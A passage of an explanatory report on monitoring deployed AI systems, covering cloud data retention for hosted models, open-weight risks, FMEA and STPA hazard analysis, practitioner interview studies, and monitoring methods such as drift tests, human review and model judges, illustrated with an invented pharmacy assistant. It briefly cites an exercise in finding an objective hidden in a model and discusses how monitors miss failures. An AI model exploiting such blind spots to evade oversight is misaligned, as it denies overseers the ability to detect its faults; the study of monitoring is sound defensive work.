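Cloud hosting adds another party, which may hold the conversations even though it built neither the model nor the product. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs Bedrock models in deployment accounts that the model developers cannot access. In an earlier version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS said it did not store prompts or replies but might share anonymised classifier metrics with the developers. From these metrics, a developer might learn how often traffic looked harmful, but not what users had asked.

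This changed for Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. AWS has since replaced that requirement and now keeps the data itself. Its own staff may review the data, but AWS does not share the content with Anthropic. AWS blocks requests to models that require retention if the customer's account is set to retain nothing.

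The rules also vary by model. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, and stores it for up to 30 days for automated analysis. It exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from this storage. Even if a customer tells Bedrock not to store a response, AWS may keep a copy for safety review, and the customer can't retrieve that copy. A customer who needs a guarantee that AWS won't keep a copy has to choose the separate zero-retention mode.

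Who holds the data depends on the cloud product as well as the cloud company. Amazon sells access to Claude through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. AWS is the data processor for Bedrock, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf, while Anthropic is the data processor for Claude Platform on AWS. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. For Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for running AI models, Anthropic names itself as the data processor. A pharmacy manager who knows only that the assistant runs "on Amazon" or "on Google" may therefore ask the wrong company for a missing conversation.

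An AWS reviewer may be able to read a flagged conversation that Anthropic cannot. But the reviewer is looking for misuse, and doesn't have the pharmacy's approved leaflets or Anthropic's knowledge of how it trained the model. If the assistant quotes an adult dose for a child, the reviewer is unlikely to recognise the error.

### Downloaded open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If a developer publishes them, the pharmacy chain can run the model on its own machines without sending any conversations outside the company. This can give patients strong protection against outside companies, although the chain could still keep too much of the conversations or let too many employees read them.

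The chain also gains access to the model's internals. Its engineers can rerun an exact version of the model and examine the calculations behind an answer, which a closed model's business interface does not allow. However, few pharmacies employ anyone who could do this work, and the chain may still lack the training data. The developer might never learn that the chain uses its model.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) quote an expert who called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version, but it can't replace the copies others have downloaded. Deployers can also train the model further, so a failure may come from a change the original developer doesn't know about. Another expert warned that people can alter models in this way to produce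 child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations don't monitor for it.

### Why neither side sees the whole failure

A deployer using a closed model is well placed to notice harm but not to find its cause in the model. The pharmacy chain knows which leaflet is correct, hears from the mother, and can find out whether the child became ill, but it can't inspect the weights or search the training data. The developer may be able to do both, and can compare the faulty version with earlier ones, but it may not know that anything happened. It could also recognise a pattern that no single deployer can see. One pharmacy would probably treat a wrong dose as an isolated accident, but the same mistake at twenty pharmacies would suggest that the model is at fault.

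Access to the model's internals would not have been enough in the invented case, because the fault was in the chain's translation software. If the fault had been in the model, the chain would have had just as much trouble finding it. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams had to discover an objective hidden in a model. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. This is only one exercise, but it suggests that people who question a model carefully from outside can miss a cause that its developer could find.

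NIST AI 800-4, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 experts from outside government and one with 157 participants. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting with works that the institute's own experts suggested. They took notes at the workshops and sorted the comments by theme. This method is good for finding which problems practitioners recognise, but it can't show how common each problem is or which solutions work.

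Poor information sharing was one of the main gaps found. Participants did not know what to pass up or down the chain of companies behind a product, or when. One was unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security flaw. Some organisations do not know which AI systems their employees use, because staff use personal accounts for work questions.

Privacy law and promises to business customers stop companies from sharing some information. Participants also mentioned that companies lack incentives to report incidents, and that some information would be useful to society but embarrassing or costly for the company that holds it. Protecting the mother's identity justifies removing details from a report about the wrong dose, but not keeping the whole failure secret. The law requires some reports, but a developer otherwise depends largely on what its customers decide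 to tell it.

Both the workshops and the papers made clear that monitoring can infringe privacy. One participant asked how to check a system's reliability from its logs while preserving privacy, and another asked how to monitor a system in a secure environment cut off from outside networks. Removing names from an incident report may not be enough, because timestamps and details of someone's activity can help an outsider work out who it was. For example, a neighbour might recognise a family from a report that a Zulu-speaking customer of a small-town branch asked about a four-year-old's fever on a particular evening.

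Automated analysis can reduce the need for people to read conversations, but one paper in the review describes a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Workshop participants wanted to know, for instance, whether a system's users were children or doctors, because that affects how much harm a failure can do. To find out, a monitor has to collect or infer more about the users, including those who had no problem with the system.

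## How does missing production data change the search for hazards?

Developers who have never seen how people use a system have to imagine what could go wrong. Test scores may not reveal these problems, because a system can score well and still be flawed, as the welfare example showed. Some of the most direct evidence on whether developers suspect such problems comes from interviews in which researchers showed practitioners a flawed model and asked if it was ready for release.

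### A room-recognition model for blind people

For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners for about an hour each. All had worked for at least three years in companies or public bodies, though their experience with image models varied. The researchers asked them to imagine taking over a project from an intern who had left. To help the company's blind users understand the spaces they live in, the intern had built a model that sorted photographs into bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms. Participants received the model's accuracy on test images, a table of which rooms it confused with which, and some example images. They then decided whether the company could release the model or should improve it first.

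The researchers had planted several problems. The intern had collected the images through Google searches, which tend to return professional photographs, but users would submit everyday pictures to the finished system. The interviewers stressed where each kind of image came from. The researchers also built misleading patterns into the images. For instance, every living room in the training data had a television and no other room did, so the model could score well by detecting televisions and then fail on a living room without one.

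The test score could not reveal these problems because the test images came from the same web collection. To find them, a participant had to look for failures that had not yet appeared, which Balayn and colleagues call proactive debugging. Reactive debugging starts from errors already visible in the results.

Most participants worked reactively, starting with the rooms that the model confused most often. Only two of the 18, both very experienced with image models, worried that users' photographs would differ from the training images. One pointed out that phone pictures taken on a cloudy day might be very dark. The other guessed that the training images came from catalogues and did not expect the model to work well in people's homes. Of the 14 participants with medium or high experience, 75 percent (ten or eleven people) discussed searching for hidden failures only when the interviewer prompted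 them. The idea was unfamiliar to the four with little experience.

Six participants worried about confident errors, where the model gives a high probability to a wrong answer. A team that has people check only the model's low-probability answers will miss these errors. Another participant would accept a mistake if the model had given a probability of 60 percent to a dining room and 39 percent to a kitchen. That is a reasonable way to judge a model, but less reasonable for this product, because a blind person who hears only "dining room" can't tell that the probabilities were close.

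### What participants assumed about real use

Several participants did not worry about the mismatch because they would try to get a representative dataset. Others planned to test the model on new images like those it would receive in use. They would suspect that it relied on the wrong details only if the error rate rose. This plan is sensible if someone can supply the images, but Balayn and colleagues point out that contracts or privacy may prevent this. Photographs of a home can show medicines, letters or children, and a blind person may not know what is in the frame. A company might have good reason to keep such pictures from its developers, who would then have only the web images.

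Participants also had to guess how common things were. One was willing to excuse an error on an unusual bathroom because such bathrooms were one in a million. The intern's collection couldn't confirm that figure, since web searches don't return a random sample of homes. Even if the figure was right, someone with that bathroom might get the wrong answer every day.

The participants' standards for release varied just as much. One wanted accuracy above 95 percent because the users were blind, while another would have compared the model with existing ones. A third said that once a model reached 99.9 percent, they no longer checked which parts of an image it relied on. But without users' photographs, a score of 99.9 percent would only show that the model was excellent at recognising rooms in images from the web. No participant had a precise way to judge how severe a failure was.

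The study covered only the period before release of one imaginary project. The participants faced no deadlines or commercial pressure, so real teams might do worse. They might also do better, since they would have more than an hour and could ask the company for users' photographs.

### When developers can see the data

Balayn's dissertation includes the room study and adds interviews with 30 developers about the social harms of models. These developers explored a dataset of hospital records to judge whether a model could predict which patients would return within 30 days. Twenty had already used a fairness toolkit, software that measures whether a model treats groups of people unequally and offers ways to reduce the difference. The other ten did the hospital task without one, took a short tutorial, and then did a second task for an insurer that wanted to predict customers' use of medical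 services to set prices.

Both datasets contained planted problems. In the insurer's data, the records missing body weight belonged mainly to women, so deleting incomplete records would repeat the mistake in the welfare example. Developers could have found such problems by inspecting the data. But only one to three of the 30, depending on the activity, recognised that routine steps such as removing outliers or handling missing values could cause harm.

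Only 20 percent mentioned the risks of distribution shift. Another 30 percent wrongly assumed that data representative of the real world always produces a fair model. Production data would not have corrected that belief, because an accurate record of past decisions includes any unfairness in them.

After the tutorial, the ten newcomers began to discuss whether their models' outputs were unfair, which had not come naturally to them before. No comparison group did a second task without a tutorial, so practice may explain part of the change. But six of the ten newcomers used the toolkits uncritically, for example by applying every available measure without asking what it meant. So did four of the nine developers with some experience of fairness work and two of the eleven with the most. Balayn found no sign that the toolkits affected how developers thought about other kinds of harm.

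One participant described a case in which the measurements alone would have misled the team. During testing, a model for allocating poverty benefits in Southern California rejected Hispanic applicants more often than others because many were not fluent in English and had trouble with the application form. The remedy was to offer the form in Spanish rather than change the model. A toolkit could have measured the gap in rejections, but to find the cause, someone had to learn how people were filling in the form.

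### Failure mode and effects analysis

Industries such as car making and aerospace have long used formal procedures to find hazards, so that they depend less on one engineer having the right idea. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a process step by step and lists the ways each step could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. The team then rates each failure for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how likely existing checks are to miss it), commonly on scales from 1 to 10 where higher is worse. It multiplies the three ratings to get a priority score and addresses the highest-scoring failures first.

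In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues adapt this method to machine learning. They work for Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous vehicles, and TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. They divide the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and list likely failures and remedies for each. The failures listed for cleaning data include bias caused by mishandling missing values.

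Several of the remedies depend on data from real-world use. Schmitt and colleagues warn under validation that an unrepresentative test set can give false confidence, and they advise developers to test with real-world data "if possible". They warn under feedback that a model's performance can decline unnoticed, and they advise developers to collect its predictions and their outcomes. A developer without production data can copy these warnings into its own analysis but can't carry out the remedies. Schmitt and colleagues also leave a demonstration of the method's benefits to future work, so the method is unproven for this purpose.

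The invented pharmacy assistant shows how missing data affects the score. Suppose that before release, the developer considers whether the assistant might give an adult dose for a child. A pharmacist rates the severity at 8. The developer guesses that occurrence could be as low as 2 if nearly all parents state the child's age clearly in English, or as high as 6 if many leave it out or write in other languages. Detection could be 3 if a pharmacist reads every reply before it goes out, or 8 if nobody does. The lowest possible score is 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 and the highest is 8 × 6 × 8 = 384.

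A range that wide can make the score useless for setting priorities. Suppose wrong answers about opening hours have a severity of 3, an occurrence of 5 and a detection rating of 5, for a score of 75. The developer can't tell whether dangerous doses should rank above or below opening hours.

In this example, a phone call to the pharmacy chain could do much to settle which problem comes first. If the chain says that nobody will read the replies, detection is 8 and the score is between 128 and 384, so the dosing problem comes first however rare it is. The developer learns this without seeing any customer's messages. If the chain says that a pharmacist will read every reply, the range is 48 to 144, and the order remains uncertain until someone finds out how often the error occurs, which can be difficult when a failure is rare.

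Even when the ratings are well informed, they are only ranks on a scale, so multiplying them to get a score of 384 doesn't mean there is eight times as much danger as with a score of 48. A sensible team would probably deal with a potentially fatal dose before wrong opening hours, regardless of their scores. More importantly, a failure that nobody lists gets no score. In the invented case, the fault was in the chain's translation software, which a model developer could easily leave out of an analysis of its own eleven steps.

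### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits faults of that kind better because the team examines the whole system, including the people in it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes four steps.

The team first lists everyone with a stake in the system and what each could lose. It then identifies the conditions that could lead to those losses and writes a rule against each one. At the pharmacy, the loss is injury to a child, the hazard is that the assistant states a dose without taking the patient's age into account, and the rule is that it must never do so.

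Next, the team draws a diagram of the controllers, which are the people or things that enforce each rule, and the feedback each one receives. The pharmacy might have a software check that looks for an age in every question about doses, and a pharmacist who gets a warning when the age is missing. Regulators and staff training can also be controllers.

In the third step, the team asks what would happen if each controller's action were absent, incorrect, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or too short. Asking about sequence is useful here because if the software checks for an age before the message is translated, it will find the age and approve the question, but the translation may then drop the age.

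Finally, the team asks why this might happen. Perhaps the chain added translation after another team had designed the check, and nobody told that team. The chain could therefore find the fault through this analysis before its first customer wrote in Zulu, but it still wouldn't know how often the translation omits an age.

The table shows which parts of each analysis a team can do in advance, using the pharmacy as the example.

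| Part of the analysis | What a team can work out before release | What requires evidence from use |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA: list of failures | Failures in the steps the team knows about | Failures that nobody thought of |
| FMEA: severity | How dangerous an adult dose is for a child | Whether parents follow the assistant's advice without checking it |
| FMEA: occurrence | A guess based on tests and similar products | How often the assistant gives a wrong dose |
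| FMEA: detection | Which checks the chain plans to have | How many wrong doses those checks catch |
| STPA: losses and hazards | Who could come to harm, and how | Harm to people the team did not consider |
| STPA: controllers and feedback | Who should receive a warning | Whether that person reads it and acts on it |
| STPA: unsafe actions and their causes | How a check could fail | Which of these failures happen, and how often |

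The row about warnings is easy to neglect. Hong and colleagues tried STPA on an app that recommends hiking trails, and their initial monitoring plan included a dashboard. On analysing the plan, they realised that nothing ensured an operator would check the dashboard regularly or keep paying attention after too many notifications. They added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month.

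### Does missing data cause developers to miss hazards?

The room study suggests that missing production data can make hazards harder to notice. Nearly all participants paid attention to errors they could see. If the test set had included users' photographs, any errors on them would probably have lowered the accuracy and appeared in the table of confusions, giving even participants who never searched for hidden failures a reason to investigate. Without those photographs, participants had to imagine the failure, and most did not do so unprompted.

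However, neither of these interview studies compared developers who had production data with developers who did not. All 18 participants in the room study had the same images. They also knew the crucial fact that the training images came from the web while users would take their own, but most did not use it. Many began discussing hidden failures after a question from the interviewer, without receiving any new data. The developers in the fairness study overlooked problems in records they could open.

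Inexperience is one alternative explanation. None of the participants in the room study had taken a course that taught a procedure for handling failures, and most had picked up their methods from colleagues, blogs and past projects. In the fairness study, developers who had discussed harms with researchers or people from other fields tended to be more critical of their own choices. One participant said the interviewer's questions, more than the toolkit, made them think about harms they would otherwise have ignored.

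Another explanation is that nobody has the job of looking for hazards. Some developers told Balayn that data scientists were responsible for dealing with harms because they knew the system best, while others named managers, clients or an ethics committee. Few worked in organisations that had decided who was responsible. Several said the work depended on whether their employer gave them time for it, and some did it as volunteers.

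Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, heard similar complaints from eight people who build complex systems, advise companies on them or teach the subject. Formal hazard analysis was mostly confined to regulated industries. Other companies had little incentive to do it, and some avoided looking for hazards because knowing about one could make them culpable. One company liked a new method but found it too complicated for its schedule. Smaller companies often thought only about the model, not the product around it. One team usually left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", though designers may well know the users best.

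These interviews are weak evidence of how common each problem is. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight of the 37 people they approached, and those who agreed probably cared more about safety than most. Two asked to see the questions in advance. The researchers suspected that people were reluctant to discuss known risks because of legal liability. If so, the interviews may understate the problem.

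Poor incentives could also explain why the data is missing. A company that won't pay for hazard analysis may not bother to negotiate for a sample of a client's records either. Overlooking a hazard can also lead to missing data, since a developer who doesn't suspect a problem with Zulu has no reason to ask for messages in Zulu. In both cases, missing data and missed hazards would occur together even if the lack of data did little harm by itself. Balayn does not claim to have separated these causes, and recommends quantitative studies to do so.

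Missing production data probably makes some hazards harder to find, especially those that depend on how people write, take photos or fill in forms. The interviews cannot show how many hazards developers miss because of it, but they give good reason to doubt that access alone would be enough for a team without the time, training or responsibility to use the data.

### Finding hazards before there is any data

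Hong and colleagues argue that developers are too quick to call a harm unforeseeable. They say that calling a consequence unintended only means that nobody anticipated it. They tested this on the trail app, a chatbot that searched a database for trails matching a user's request, such as dog-friendly ones. They chose the app because it looked harmless.

They used GPT-4o, a language model much weaker than today's best, to help identify 20 groups of people with a stake in the app and 145 losses those groups could suffer. From these they got 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The model could go through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The hazards included users being unable to withdraw consent to the use of their data, and the app sending people to ecologically sensitive areas or recommending trails in dangerous conditions. The researchers say they would not have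 thought of many of the hazards without the procedure.

The exercise shows that a team can produce a long and useful list of hazards without any production data. The researchers did not compare the list with what later happened to the app's users, so its completeness is unknown. They worked out safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards, and some of the harms they found were minor or far-fetched. To choose which of 1,159 possible hazards to work on, a team needs the same information about frequency and detection that was missing from the FMEA score. Hong and colleagues also warn that developers without safety training may analyze hazards superficially or leave too much of the analysis to the language model.

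Developers can still look for some hazards before they have production data. The two participants who worried about dark or unpolished photographs had no more information than the other 16. A checklist question about how users' pictures would differ from the training images might have led more of them to the same concern. This kind of analysis also exposes no private messages, and it can help a developer make a narrower request for data later. A pharmacy chain is more likely to share fifty questions about children's doses, with the names removed, than a year of conversations.

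### Hazards that never appear as errors

Production data is of limited use when the hazard lies in a system's purpose, as with the facial recognition plans in Iran. The insurer's model is a less obvious case. If it predicted perfectly which customers would need the most medical care, the insurer could charge sick people more, which one developer thought unethical. Improving the model would make this practice more effective, and a log of a perfect model's predictions would contain no errors to investigate.

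The definition of a correct answer can also hide a hazard. The hospital model had to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days, so a patient who came back on day 31 counted as a success. One developer questioned where that limit came from. A monitor that compared predictions with the hospital's records would not prompt that question, because the records would use the same limit.

Some harms happen before a system produces any output. Training can use a great deal of energy, and companies may pay people poorly to label the data. Only three of the 30 developers discussed these workers' conditions. Investigating these harms requires evidence other than users' conversations.

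STPA can reveal some of these hazards because the team starts with what people could lose rather than what the model could get wrong. The trail app could describe a fragile area accurately, suit the user's request, and still damage the area by sending too many visitors there. However, finding such a hazard doesn't give a developer the power to remove it. Participants often told Balayn that they could explain a harm to the client, but that the client would decide whether to release the system.

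## How do teams monitor a model when nobody has checked the answers?

The pharmacy chain can use hazard analysis to identify which failures to worry about, but once the assistant is in use, it must find out whether they are happening. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and a pharmacist has time to check 20 of them. For the other 9,980, the chain has only indirect evidence, such as changes in what customers ask, changes in how the assistant answers, or another model's evaluations of those answers.

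### Current practice

In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Seventy-seven percent said they monitored their deployed systems: 47 percent mainly with automated tools, 19 percent by hand, 9 percent through user feedback, and 2 percent with a mixture. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most deployed models were not monitored at all. The two results may be compatible, because someone who monitors one model can leave several others unmonitored.

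Much of this monitoring has little to do with whether answers are right. Of the problems that participants described, 38 percent concerned the quality of the model's output, 25 percent slow responses and 14 percent infrastructure. When asked how long it took to find and fix a problem, 44 percent said one or two days, and about 40 percent said three days to more than a week. Those times cover only problems that somebody noticed. Another 11 percent of participants reported no problems, but they didn't monitor their systems, so they may have missed some.

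Few participants complained about missing ground truth. However, only about a third answered the question on difficulties, and a team that mainly watches response times doesn't need ground truth. Engineers who tried to judge their models' predictions found the lack of it a much bigger obstacle. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in use. One said, "I have no idea how well [models] actually perform on live data." That engineer's feedback arrived at least two weeks late, and sometimes it didn't arrive at all.

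The table lists the main methods and whether each would catch the pharmacy assistant's wrong dose.

| Method | What the team compares | What it can detect | Would it catch the wrong dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift test | Recent inputs with an earlier sample | Broken data and changes in what people ask | No, if the fault was there from the start |
| Proxy measure | Recent outputs with their usual pattern | Sudden changes in the model's behaviour | Perhaps, if the team compares languages |
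| Delayed outcome | Outputs with what happened later | Errors that leave a record | Perhaps, after a child falls ill |
| Staged release | Results at each stage with results before it | Common failures, before they reach everyone | Only if someone checks the answers |
| Silent running | A hidden model's outputs with the current model's, or with real outcomes | Differences between versions | No, if both versions use the same faulty translation |
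| Human review | A sample of answers with ground truth | Any failure the reviewer recognises | Yes, if the sample includes one and the reviewer reads Zulu |
| Model judge | Every answer with written criteria | Failures that the criteria describe | Yes, if it has the right leaflet and the original message |

### Tests for changes in the input

An input drift test compares recent inputs with a reference sample, usually from a period when the model worked well. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The team sorts the inputs into categories and finds each category's share of the recent inputs, *a*, and of the reference sample, *e*. It then adds up the following quantity over all the categories:

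PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

If nothing has changed, the score is 0. A common rule of thumb is to ignore scores below 0.1. Suppose the pharmacy uses two categories, Zulu and everything else, and Zulu's share of messages rises from 2 to 4 percent. The score is 0.02 × ln(0.04/0.02) − 0.02 × ln(0.96/0.98), or about 0.014, so a team following the rule would ignore a doubling of Zulu's share. That share would have to rise above 8 percent before the score reached 0.1.

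Drift tests also raise alarms when nothing is wrong. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that PSI gave frequent false alarms when each batch contained fewer than about 200 inputs. Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If a test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent, assuming the days are independent. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of tests. In the simulation, this cut false alarms substantially but often made real drift harder to detect.

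Engineers who get too many alarms stop responding to them. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that about 90 percent of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one in years that had justified getting up at night. Another engineer's company was working on a model that would decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on similar ones. Fewer alerts would probably make the job more bearable, but if engineers had been wrong to ignore a certain kind of alert, the model would learn to hide it. A team in the study by Leest and colleagues used a simpler solution, treating a change as important only when several signals moved together, for example when an input had more missing values and the predictions also shifted.

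Even a real shift in the data may do no damage. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead proposes tracking disagreement between models. Models that fit the old data about equally well should also agree on similar new data, so if they begin to disagree, some of them must be wrong. This method needs no checked answers, but it can't detect a mistake that all the models share. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of checked answers with the model's own predictions to estimate how badly the model is doing, and raises an alarm only if the estimate is well above its normal level. This is closer to what a team wants to know, but someone has to supply the checked answers.

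Drift tests are still worth running because they take few resources and are good at catching broken data, the main kind of fault reported in six of the seven focus groups. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* recommends that hospitals monitor model inputs as well as accuracy, since monitoring accuracy alone will probably miss a change in the inputs unless the model does far worse on some classes than on others.

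However, a drift test is of little use against a fault that was present from the start. If the pharmacy's translation software has dropped children's ages since the first day, the reference sample contains the same fault. In a similar case, one team that Leest and colleagues met took a few months to notice that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data.

Some teams respond to drift by retraining the model on recent data at regular intervals, without working out what changed. One company in the study by Shankar and colleagues retrained a model every day so it would never be out of date for long. Retraining can make a model worse when the change is temporary. A financial technology team told Leest and colleagues that its model had adapted to passing events and then performed worse once those events were over.

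### Proxy measures and delayed outcomes

A proxy measure is something a team can count immediately that tends to change when errors increase. Six of the seven focus groups tracked the pattern of the model's own predictions, which was the most common proxy. Teams also wrote rules for plausible values, such as requiring a customer's age to be between 0 and 120. With a language model, a team might count refusals, answers that cite no source, requests for a human, or poor ratings from users.

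A well-chosen proxy could reveal the pharmacy's failure. Suppose 40 percent of the assistant's dosing answers in English give a child's dose, but only 5 percent of its dosing answers in Zulu do. The chain would have good reason to investigate, even without knowing the right answer to any question. The difference might still have a harmless explanation, such as Zulu-speaking customers asking mostly about their own medicines.

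People within a company may disagree about what the proxy should show. According to Leest and colleagues, data scientists tended to call a model correct if its predictions matched the true rate in the population, while managers wanted it to trigger a steady number of actions. Some qualities are also hard to quantify. Van der Maden and colleagues write that Google's NotebookLM team, whose product turns documents into AI-generated podcasts, found yes-or-no ratings and numerical scales inadequate for judging whether a podcast was entertaining.

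Real outcomes are better evidence than proxies, but they often come too late to prevent harm. One insurance team interviewed by Pan and colleagues learned of its agent's mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' care. Coding agents are an exception, because a team can run the code and its tests straight away.

Outcomes can be hard to interpret even when they are known quickly. Online shops can see within minutes whether a customer buys something, but a practitioner in online retail told Leest and colleagues that changes in business results were difficult to attribute to a new model. The effects are small, and the market and the rest of the software change at the same time.

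### Why averages hide harm

An average can also hide a sudden change, as it hid the problem with Zulu. Suppose 1 percent of the pharmacy's customers write in Tsonga, another South African language, and 5 percent of answers in each language contain an error. If an update raises the error rate in Tsonga to 40 percent and doesn't change the rate in any other language, the overall rate rises only from 5 percent to 5.35 percent (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 40).

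The chain would need about 63,000 checked answers from before the update, and as many from after it, to have an 80 percent chance of telling 5.35 percent from 5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. If it looked only at conversations in Tsonga, about 25 checked answers from each period would be enough.

Teams that break down their results by categories such as country or type of customer find faults they would otherwise miss. Four of the seven focus groups did this. In one case, a model began to produce more false positives for some categories and more false negatives for others, errors that can partly cancel out in an average. Because every category had changed, the team suspected a fault in its own systems. The cause was a failed service that the model depended on.

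But a team has to know which groups to look at and record who belongs to them. Disability and ethnicity are harder to detect from a message than language is, and a pharmacy may have no good reason to ask about them. Small groups also tend to have few checked answers, as one participant in the survey by Naveed and colleagues complained. If a team tests 50 groups separately, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it should expect two or three false alarms each time it runs the tests.

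Engineers can also start from the failures and look for what they have in common. At one company in the study by Shankar and colleagues, three people met weekly to review failed predictions. Analysts then collected similar examples, which the team added to its tests. This can reveal a group that nobody had thought to define, but only if the meeting covers some of that group's failures.

### Staged release and silent running

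Many of the companies in that study released a new model to a small share of customers and then to larger shares. Some tried it on their own staff first. One chatbot team pretended to be abusive customers to see whether the bot would swear back. Engineers looked at the results themselves before moving a model to the next stage.

Staged release limits the damage from a bad model, but the early stages can be too small to reveal rare failures. If 1 percent of the pharmacy's traffic goes to a new version, that version handles 100 conversations a day. Suppose it gives a wrong dose in 0.4 percent of them, the rate in the earlier example. The new version would have to run for more than a week to have a 95 percent chance of giving at least one wrong dose, and nobody would know about the error unless someone checked the answer. A team that moves to the next stage after three days with no reported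 problems has learned little about failures of this kind.

In silent running, or shadow mode, the new model processes real inputs but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial at GOSH, a children's hospital in London. A model predicted how long each patient would stay, and the hospital stored its predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians. The researchers then compared the predictions with the actual stays. The predictions could not have affected how long patients stayed, because clinicians had not seen them.

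Conversations are harder to test this way because a user's next message depends on the reply they saw. If the silent assistant asks for the child's age, the mother never sees the question and can't answer it. The chain can compare the two assistants' first replies, but if both rely on the same faulty translation, they may give the same wrong dose. Silent running exposes nobody to the second model's mistakes, but it does send people's private messages to a model that doesn't help them.

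Hospitals have no settled way to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that an international review found large differences in how researchers ran them and what they measured. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire medical models in routine use.

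### Human review and rare failures

A person who checks an answer against the right leaflet can spot failures that nobody thought to count. Of the 31 practitioners who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluated their agents, 74 percent had people check the output, 52 percent used model judges, and some did both. Three-quarters of the case-study teams had no set of test questions with known answers, so they depended on user feedback, monitoring, and comparisons between versions in use.

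People can't check very much, though. One company in the study by Shankar and colleagues hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day. The rarer a failure is, the more conversations a team has to check to find it. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *n* is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is very close to 3/*p* when *p* is small.

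If a failure occurs in 0.4 percent of conversations, 3/*p* is 750 conversations, which would take more than five weeks to read at 20 a day. If it occurs in one conversation in 100,000, 3/*p* is 300,000, which would take 41 years. Even after reading that many, reviewers could expect to find only about three failures, too few to estimate the prevalence well and perhaps too few to find the cause.

The same arithmetic limits what reviewers can conclude from finding no failures. If they read 300,000 conversations and find none, they can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 100,000 conversations contains a failure. A service with ten million conversations a day could still have up to 100 failures daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people use language models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.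 The paper adapts methods from physics and chemistry to steer a model towards unusual outputs, so that studying them takes much less computation. The developer has to choose a measurable property of the output to steer by, which is difficult if nobody has thought of the failure.

Reviewers can find errors with less reading by choosing which conversations to read. If one conversation in 50 concerns a child's dose, and all the dangerous errors occur in those conversations, a pharmacist who reads only those can find as many dangerous errors as one who reads a random sample 50 times as large. But reviewers who select conversations this way will miss any dangerous errors that occur elsewhere. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed guarded against this by sending experts the answers in which a model judge had low confidence, along with a random sample of those in which it had high confidence.

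### Model judges

Teams can use a model judge to check every conversation. But when failures are rare, most of the conversations that even a very accurate judge flags are false alarms.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge flags 90 percent of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and 0.1 percent of harmless ones (its false positive rate). In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 8 percent of its flags would be correct, and staff who read everything it flagged would read about 11 harmless private conversations for each harmful one.

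The judge's raw count would also be misleading, because the judge flags 0.109 percent of conversations, 11 times the true prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that for rare events, the false positive rate affects such a count far more than the number of cases the judge misses, because there are so many harmless conversations that it could wrongly flag. If the judge's false positive rate rose from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, perhaps because customers had started using new slang, its count would nearly double without any increase in harm.

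### Correcting for the judge's errors

A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct the count. Epidemiologists have long used the same formula for imperfect medical tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that the judge passes, which is 99.9 percent here. The example gives (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.0001, which is the correct figure of one in 10,000.

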